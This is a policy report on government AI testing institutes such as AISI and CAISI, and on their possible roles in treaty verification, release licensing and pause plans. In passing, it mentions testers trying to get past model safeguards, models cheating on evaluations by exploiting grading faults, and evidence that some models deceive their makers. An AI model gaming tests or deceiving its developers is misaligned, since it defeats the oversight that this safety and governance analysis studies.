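# Government AI testing institutes in plans to halt AI, to win the race for it or to spread its use

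## What a government AI testing institute is and the four jobs proposed for it

A government AI testing institute is a public body whose technical staff test AI models and report what they find to ministers, other agencies or the public. The two best-known examples are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and attackers can use the same skills. Without a testing institute, a government has to rely largely on the company selling a model to find out how capable it is.

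Government AI testing has unusually broad support. Its supporters include campaigners for a halt to AI development, strategists who want their own country to win the AI race, the companies in that race, and writers who think talk of a race is overblown. They want the testers to do different jobs, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear what a test involves.

### One test, from access to report

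Suppose the question is whether a new model could help an attacker break into a company's network.

Someone first has to decide which models are worth testing. Legislators often use training compute as a rough guide. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common estimate for a typical language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat below the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Compute is only a proxy for ability, which is one reason to test models.

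The developer then gives the institute access, usually through a remote connection to a near-final version, and keeps the model itself on its own servers. Testers do best with both the product that customers will use and a version without the training and filters that make the product refuse dangerous requests. With only the product, they can tell from a refusal that a safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model is able to do what was asked.

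The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, rewrite the instructions, sometimes train the model further, and let it try again after a failure. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p* in a single try, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. Two institutes could test the same model on the same task and publish very different figures because one allowed more attempts.

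The central part of the exercise is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, not what it tends to do or how well its safeguards hold. For the network question, staff might build a simulated company with known weaknesses and record how far the model gets on its own. Other questions need human volunteers. To find out whether a model would help a novice with laboratory work, testers can give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how many in each finish the task. The difference is called uplift, which means how much better a person performs with a model's help than without it.

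Staff then test the version with its safeguards on, trying to talk, trick or script their way past them. The useful result is how much effort this takes, since a determined tester will often get through. The AI Security Institute lists safeguards as one of its research areas, along with cyber misuse, alignment (how reliably systems behave as their makers intend), control of systems that may not behave that way, and whether models can do AI research or copy themselves without help. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that outside researchers can build on it.

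Testers have to read the records of what the model did before they report its scores. The model may have found an answer online or exploited a fault in the grading, and either would spoil the result. The problem is common enough that CAISI has devoted a research post to cheating in tests of AI agents.

The report normally goes to officials and to the developer, who can still fix weaknesses before release. Any public version leaves out details that would help an attacker. The developer may also use the findings as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone with authority still has to decide whether the whole argument is good enough.

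### Two institutes and many names

Britain and the United States launched their institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Both were originally called the "AI Safety Institute" and have since been renamed.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the governance researcher Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the institute's scope also narrowed towards national security and no longer included bias, discrimination or wider social harms.

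The US institute grew out of a 2023 executive order under Joe Biden. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the Trump administration to shift its focus from safety to acceleration. The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but the testing continued. Axios also reported that the current director, Chris Fall, took over after his predecessor lasted four days in the job.

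The latest change came in September 2026, when President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name is not evidence about the systems the center tests. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

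Other countries have set up similar bodies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 governments agreed to link them in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was supposed to coordinate testing across borders. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping the word "safety". Rost judges that the network has weakened since the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing, and calls its coordinating role increasingly nominal.

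### Powers, money and staff

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. Ministers set up AISI by their own decision, without an act of Parliament. It cannot compel disclosure, demand changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe. Rost adds that when a lab declines to give access before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but states that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access to new models, disclose incidents or act when their own safety assessments differ from the government's. The ten gaps it listed in Britain's framework include the lack of statutory powers to obtain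 models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

That may change, because in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the clause as one that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The bill had not passed by the end of November.

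CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign models, and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The agreements provide for tests before and after release. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the June 2026 executive order on early access to models cannot be read as making that access a licensing requirement.

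Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside research, gets some of its money from companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The American institute's page gives neither a budget nor a headcount.

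Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as Narayan (2026) recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. AISI has far more staff but weaker powers, because the Factory Act let inspectors enter a working mill without the owner's consent.

### What the testers would be for

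Four jobs recur in proposals for these institutes. Treaty verification means giving states evidence that other states are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Release gating means testing a model so that an authority can decide whether to permit, delay, restrict or forbid its release. Threat assessment means informing a government how its own and its rivals' models could affect national security. Public reassurance means giving citizens good reasons to trust or distrust AI systems and their makers. A fifth possibility is for an institute to test models and publish the results without intervening in releases.

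| Job | Who needs the answer | What they do with it | How public it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty verification | Governments that have signed the agreement, above all those that distrust one another | Stay in the agreement, ask for an inspection, or respond to a breach | Open to every party; the public may see only the conclusion |
| Release gating | A minister or regulator with legal power over releases | Permit, delay, restrict or forbid the release | Decision and reasons public; dangerous details and trade secrets withheld |
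| Threat assessment | Ministers, armed forces, intelligence agencies | Strengthen defences and plan for what rivals can do | Mostly secret, with warnings to those who must act on them |
| Public reassurance | Citizens, businesses, legislators | Decide what to use, what to trust and what laws to ask for | Fully public, including the bad results |
| Measurement without power over releases | Researchers, standards bodies, buyers, developers | Compare models, improve tests, write standards | Methods and results public, short of what would help an attacker |

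Both existing institutes formally belong in the last row, since they measure and advise but leave decisions to the developer. In practice, their governments already use them for more than that. CAISI's work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies amounts to threat assessment, although its own evaluations are unclassified and the secret part of the work presumably happens elsewhere.

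AISI has gone furthest in addressing the public. On 30 November 2026 it published, at Prime Minister Andy Burnham's request, a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute concluded that AI may outrun people's capacity to supervise and restrain it if development continues as it is, though it called this judgement highly uncertain. It also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Although the letter isn't soothing, it counts as public reassurance in the sense above, because the aim of that job is well-founded trust, which sometimes means trusting less.

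No institute verifies a treaty yet, because no treaty limits AI. Burnham has taken a small step toward that job by offering AISI's expertise to other countries. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. One of its four proposed principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. That principle would cover companies, but the plan does not include the harder task of checking whether other states are keeping their word.

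### Who is asking

The demand for these jobs comes from five directions.

A halt plan is a proposal to stop the development of more capable general AI, usually by international agreement. Each country would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and these plans would use testers for part of that checking.

Groups of leading AI scientists have drawn up roadmaps that would let AI development continue under conditions. The usual condition is that, before releasing a powerful model, a developer must show evidence of its safety that an independent body can examine.

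The frontier labs, the companies that train frontier models, have their own proposals, which combine government testing with a company's internal safety rules. The labs differ on how far the government tester's findings should bind them.

A race plan is a proposal for one country or alliance to develop the most advanced AI first and keep its lead. Its supporters want testers who can tell the government how capable its own models are and how close its rivals are to catching up.

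A diffusion plan treats AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology whose benefits and risks depend on how people adopt it. Its supporters want good public measurement of how systems perform in use, and would generally let developers decide whether to release them.

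## Halt plans: testing as part of treaty verification

One of the most detailed proposals for checking that countries have stopped training stronger AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It aims to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and offer the text as something to work towards.

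### Limits on training and on chips

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models, because anyone can download many of them and no treaty could recall them.

The upper limit is slightly below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but would need a special exemption to train another of the same size.

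Most of the draft deals with chips, because a limit on training means little if nobody can detect the training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. At a realistic but optimistic pace, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. An owner could therefore exceed the lower limit undetected but would find it impractical to reach the banned range. A lower chip threshold would be safer but much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

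Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Inspectors would then monitor how the clusters are used through cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun declared work to check that it matches the declaration. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could still serve customers but could not carry out a large training run. If inspectors could not verify what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

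Other researchers also think this kind of checking looks feasible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would first have to build and install special verification hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would stop training runs above a critical amount of compute.

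The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, on which they would initially be the only members. Both must agree before the council acts, and either can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 countries that decided mostly by majority. The newer plan is more realistic about power, but it makes inspections easier to block. A majority could order a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site under the earlier version, whereas now either the United States or China could block one on its own territory, leaving the other country to rely on its own intelligence services.

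Capability evaluation has only a supporting role in treaty verification. Testers can examine only the models they are given, and a state that had secretly trained a forbidden model would keep it hidden. Finding such a model would depend on chip records, spies, whistleblowers and inspections. The testers would work mainly on the smaller models that the treaty allows.

### From a declared training run to a test result

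Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is in the monitored range. China first reports the run to the technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the company uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

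Under Article XIII, the technical body may require evaluations of any model produced by a declared training run, but it does not have to. Its officials choose the methods and run the tests, either on its premises or in a monitored cluster. According to the commentary, they could also search the training data for signs that the company had trained the model for something dangerous, such as automating AI research.

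The draft handles secrecy between rival states by withholding the model from other governments unless its owner agrees to share it. Their officials may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can release details to member states or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

The United States and China would see far more, because Article X requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Under the two articles, the summaries seem to be meant for everyone else.

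The results help the technical body decide whether to change the limits on training, the size of cluster that owners must declare, the rules on chip use, or the boundaries of permitted research. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes their purpose more narrowly, as updating the training thresholds. The results do not certify a model as safe or clear it for release.

In an emergency the Director-General can tighten the training limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A test showing that the limits were too loose would therefore have no lasting effect on them if either the United States or China vetoed the change. The veto also appears to cover orders to pause a run, so although American inspectors could prevent the Chinese company from starting a run, China could block a later order to pause it.

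### Why a fixed compute limit goes out of date

The limits need revising because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If an ability takes *C*₀ FLOP today, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 3ᵗ

If the compute needed to train a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 10²² after about 4.2. At that point a developer could train a model as capable as today's banned ones in a run too small to need reporting.

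Small clusters become a problem sooner, because sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about 81 days to perform 1.1 × 10²³. To keep the same margin, the treaty would have to lower its limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to fewer than two after two years. Ordinary computers would become a problem next, since MIRI estimates that an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

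A run of 5 × 10²² FLOP looks the same on a declaration form in the first year and the third, even if the later model is far more capable, but tests can show the difference. Suppose a model trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP matches the scores of one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP two years earlier. The testers have then measured a ninefold fall in the compute needed to reach those scores, and the technical body would have to divide its limits by about nine to keep them tied to the same level of capability.

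The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to about 2.4.

Tests can detect this kind of progress but cannot slow it, so the draft also restricts research. Article VIII covers training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Part of the technical body would decide which of this work states must monitor and which they must forbid. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The approved list of training techniques would also help inspectors catch violations, because an unfamiliar method in a declared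 run would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

Even a partial ban could make a large difference. If it cut the yearly gain from threefold to 30%, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take about 17.5 years. Nobody knows what rate a ban would achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and track. But they admit that a handful of people working on a new approach with common hardware might escape notice. They expect some progress to continue despite the ban, and measuring that progress is the main reason for Article XIII.

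Countries outside the treaty could also continue their research. In a post about such countries, MIRI accepts that this research would reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI. It expects a state with few chips to need many years to overcome the treaty members' advantage.

The proposed limits are already becoming less restrictive as algorithms improve. The team set them for the algorithms of mid-2025, and MIRI's summary of May 2026 repeats the same numbers. On the trend of threefold improvement a year, 10²⁴ FLOP in May 2026 was equivalent to about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. The team left some room for such progress, but that margin shrinks with every year that passes without an agreement. The conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), published in July, keeps the same framework and repeats the warning that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

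### Plans in which a test can stop development

Other plans give testers more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let development continue at first. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, describes the treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* as a proposal to pause AI when safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable.

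Scholefield and colleagues would use a compute threshold to decide which models get examined. They give no figure for it and would let the institutes set and revise it. Public testers with access to a model's inner workings would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, and could require a safety case from the developer. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that development paused. These rules would also apply to an international laboratory.

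The proposal is less clear about who orders a pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but its detailed provisions have the institutes determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk and the states enforce the pause. The proposal also doesn't say what should happen if tests leave the institutes unsure, which is likely with a new kind of model. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause arises when they determine that it does.

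An institute may also get deep access only to models made in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect that the institutes will have to recognise one another's results. China would have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. The MIRI draft avoids some of this difficulty by putting inspectors from both countries at the same site.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. The agency would approve training runs for models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, and would approve releases after testing. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so some runs that the MIRI draft does not restrict would need the agency's approval.

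A stricter rule would let developers train systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if they could guarantee those systems' safety. It would cover any system that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The last criterion requires a forecast, since the model does not exist yet. PauseAI (2025) replaced that criterion with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A score threshold is easier to apply than a general comparison with GPT-4, but a good exam score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

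The April 2026 version of PauseAI (2026) calls the agency the AI Safety Agency and adds a political veto. A superhuman system would have to pass the tests before release, but a large enough group of countries could block it even if it was safe, for example because they objected to its values or instructions.

ControlAI, another campaign group, first proposed strict compute limits. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone except a single, highly secure international laboratory, and regulation of the tier below. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set the cap at only 10²¹ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

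ControlAI's later plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first create laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international bodies strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the last phase, scientists would develop a proper science of measuring intelligence, along with ways to build powerful AI that people can control. The prohibition would therefore start well before scientists had the tests that might justify lifting it.

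In its briefs for legislators, ControlAI proposes turning existing testing institutes into independent national regulators that license developers. Whether a model falls under the rules would depend on its training compute and its score on "general intelligence benchmarks". In the brief for Britain, ControlAI proposes giving AISI these powers by statute and lists abilities that the regulator should prohibit, including unauthorised copying and autonomous self-improvement. The regulator would have to test models for these abilities to enforce the prohibitions.

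The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, opposes this idea. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for developers that relies most directly on test results and does not need a treaty. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told to pause related work too. They resume only after taking adequate precautions and meeting certain safety thresholds.

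| Plan | What compute triggers | What a test result or forecast triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ | A pause during a monitored run; otherwise new limits for everyone | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Examination above a threshold still to be set | A pause if the risk is unacceptable | Institutes judge, states enforce |
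| PauseAI, 2024 version | A requirement to guarantee safety above 10²⁵ FLOP | The same requirement if a model is likely to exceed GPT-4; no release if it has dangerous capabilities | International agency |
| ControlAI, briefs | Licensing above thresholds still to be set | Licensing above certain benchmark scores; a ban on listed abilities | National regulators |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Nothing | A pause by the developer and its competitors | Developers |

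### The case against relying on evaluation

Halt advocates worry most that testing comes too late. Testers cannot examine a model until someone has trained it, and by then a thief could steal a copy or the developer could start using it. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. That would be more intrusive and probably much harder, because governments would have to tell dangerous uses of a finished model from harmless ones.

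Testing during training reduces this risk, which is why the MIRI draft and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both provide for it. But testing cannot remove the risk, because a model may gain an important ability between tests, and someone could steal a checkpoint, which is itself a working model.

The timing argument depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models were not obviously capable of research that would substantially advance superintelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then, so a government considering the treaty now would need new tests to find out whether this was still true. Article XIII might not provide them, because it covers models from declared training, and the strongest existing models would all predate the agreement unless someone trained them further.

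A second worry is that testers do not know everything to look for. Miotti and Wasil argue that nobody can foresee every way AI might cause harm, or every ability that might make the harm possible. PauseAI accepts testing before release but warns against relying on it fully. Scholefield and colleagues note that AISI itself has said evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Miotti and Wasil would therefore require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Ideally, developers would explain how their systems reach conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments for now. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, expects governments to need proof of danger before they act. He wants tests whose results would be hard to dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether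 a model enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would need tests like this, because governments would have to halt valuable projects based on the results, and a high score on a biology quiz would probably not persuade them to do so.

Critics of compute limits reply that FLOP is a crude proxy for danger. Training with more compute has usually produced more capable models, but this pattern may not hold. Some limits also leave out compute used for further training or for letting a model work longer on its answers, although both can make it more capable. The figures that Scholefield and colleagues collected from proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference that shows how little anyone knows about where danger begins. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold to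 pick out models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that. Compute is more practical because a developer can estimate it before a training run and inspectors can check it during one. That is a good reason to put compute first in a treaty, but not to make testing optional, as Article XIII does, because the limits can only be as good as the technical body's knowledge of what a given amount of compute can produce.

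Some work on testing could begin without a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States set up a government team to assess domestic and foreign models, and work with China on standards for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In their illustrative path to an agreement, the two countries would later exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs. They would then try out verification methods together, though these trials would concern chip monitoring.

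Halt campaigners are also pressing companies to cooperate with existing institutes. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an open letter in which 63 British politicians criticised Google DeepMind for failing to keep its safety commitments. DeepMind later gave AISI pre-release access to Gemini 3 Pro, and the campaign claims part of the credit.

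## Scientists' roadmaps: testing as a condition of release

Under a release gate, developers can keep building more capable AI, but they need a public authority's permission before they offer a new model to the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early detailed design in July 2023, four months before Britain and the United States launched their institutes. It proposed that governments license the wide release of frontier models, and possibly their development as well.

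Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not every author endorsed every claim. They worried that models could have unexpected dangerous abilities, that users would get round safeguards, and that copies would spread quickly. Even so, they thought requiring licences would be excessive for the models of 2023. They wanted licences only for the riskiest work, once evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

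A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. Requiring a licence for development is less common, but Anderljung and colleagues found American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must register and accept inspections. The argument for licensing development, which halt advocates also make, is that a model can do harm before its release.

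Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) took a harder line in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Andrew Yao, China's first winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They want regulators to require risk assessments, with consequences for developers who fail them, and to make developers prove their systems are safe enough. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it.

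### The gate, step by step

The two proposals fit together into one procedure. Suppose a company has trained a general assistant that can help scientists design vaccines.

The company first has to know whether the rules cover its model. Anderljung and colleagues would start with models that take a very large amount of compute to train, and refine the definition later. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Only a test can show whether a model has reached those capabilities, so a rule requiring tests before release would probably still need a compute threshold to determine which models to test.

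Testers then need access to the model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would let outside auditors work on the developer's premises from the start of development, look inside the model and train it further. Institutes usually get only a remote connection to a nearly finished model. Testers also need enough time and money, since a shallow test can give false assurance.

Meanwhile the company writes its safety case, which must identify the hazards, such as a user who wants help making a virus more dangerous, describe the safeguards, and show that the remaining risk is below a limit set by the government. Its claims must be ones that evidence could prove wrong. An inspector can check the claim that expert testers failed to get past the safeguards in 200 hours of trying, but not the claim that the safeguards are strong. The risk depends on uplift, the help a model gives beyond what people could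 get without it, so instructions that a novice could already find in a library add little.

The authority's experts review the safety case and run their own tests. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate how the findings could determine what happens next.

| Finding | Example from 2023 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Release with no extra restrictions |
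| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who can obtain the model itself |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with tested safeguards and a ban on some uses |
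| Severe risk that nobody can reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

The vaccine assistant belongs in the third row. Its developer might have to check customers' identities and stop them from training the model further. The permission would be provisional, because users may discover abilities that the testers missed, especially once they connect the model to other tools. The developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment about every three months and before any large update. If the model proved more dangerous than it had seemed, the developer would have to tighten the safeguards, and a regulator could withdraw the licence.

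Neither proposal assigns these tasks to an existing testing institute. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave open which agency should enforce the rules. An institute could do the testing while a separate regulator made the decision.

### Who has to prove what

If an institute only provides information, the developer still decides whether to release a system. Making testing a condition of release takes that decision away from the developer, but the effect depends on what the authority does when the evidence is inconclusive.

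The two proposals differ on the second row of the table, where the testers have found no severe risk but remain unsure. Anderljung and colleagues would allow the release with precautions, and could drop the precautions after a year if no clear evidence of danger had emerged. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reject the assumption that powerful models are "safe unless proven unsafe". They would require the company to show that the risk was acceptable, so uncertainty would count against the company.

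A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause a disaster if released, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless model. Release has the lower expected cost when *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* < *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If the disaster would do 99 times as much harm as the delay, the authority should allow the release only when *p* is below 1%. If the tests lead officials to estimate *p* at 3%, an authority that needs proof of danger to block a release would allow the model, while one that needs proof of safety to allow it would not. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues believe that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, which means that *L* is much larger than *D*. Nobody has good figures for either quantity, and critics can accept the algebra but dispute the ratio, since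 holding back a useful medical model also leads to deaths.

Putting the burden on developers also has practical advantages. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so a rule that blocks release only after proof of danger will let some dangerous models through. Governments may not be able to hire enough experts quickly, and developers know their own systems best. Bearing the burden also gives companies a reason to pay for better tests, because Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want wide safety margins wherever the tests are poor.

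They also make the political argument that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree on this rule, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe. If the sceptics are right and progress stalls, developers will have little trouble meeting the rule.

Luca Righetti expects almost the reverse of this in the debate about halting AI, where he thinks governments will want proof of danger before they act. Legislators could resolve the difference by setting the burden of proof in law before a valuable model is waiting for a decision, but persuading them to do so may be just as hard.

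Governments would still need their own testers if companies had to prove their systems safe. A company that writes its own safety case can choose favourable evidence, and an official without expertise may accept it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose that governments run independent evaluations and make developers liable if their safety claims prove false. Liability would help least in a catastrophe, because the company could not pay for the damage.

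### Which documents ask for a gate

Many of the same scientists have also contributed to documents with other purposes. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chairs the International AI Safety Report and has signed all five statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. Because of this overlap, the documents are not independent endorsements of the same policy, and some recommend no policy.

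The IDAIS statements come closest to the *Science* paper. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the signatories in Beijing in March 2024 called for a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, was among them. These "red lines" don't specify how a tester would establish that a model can't do these things.

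The Venice statement of September 2024 recommends requiring developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, and making market access depend on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* from IDAIS (2024) also calls for states to encourage AI safety institutes and for independent audits.

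The scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 and discussed evidence that some models already deceive their makers. They then asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release. A government could require both without giving anyone the power to refuse a release.

The meeting in London in April 2026 had a narrower focus. The scientists warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists stronger safeguards, protection of critical infrastructure and better evaluation capacity among their priorities. Better evaluation capacity would support a rule that makes testing a condition of release, but it would be just as useful to an institute with no power over releases.

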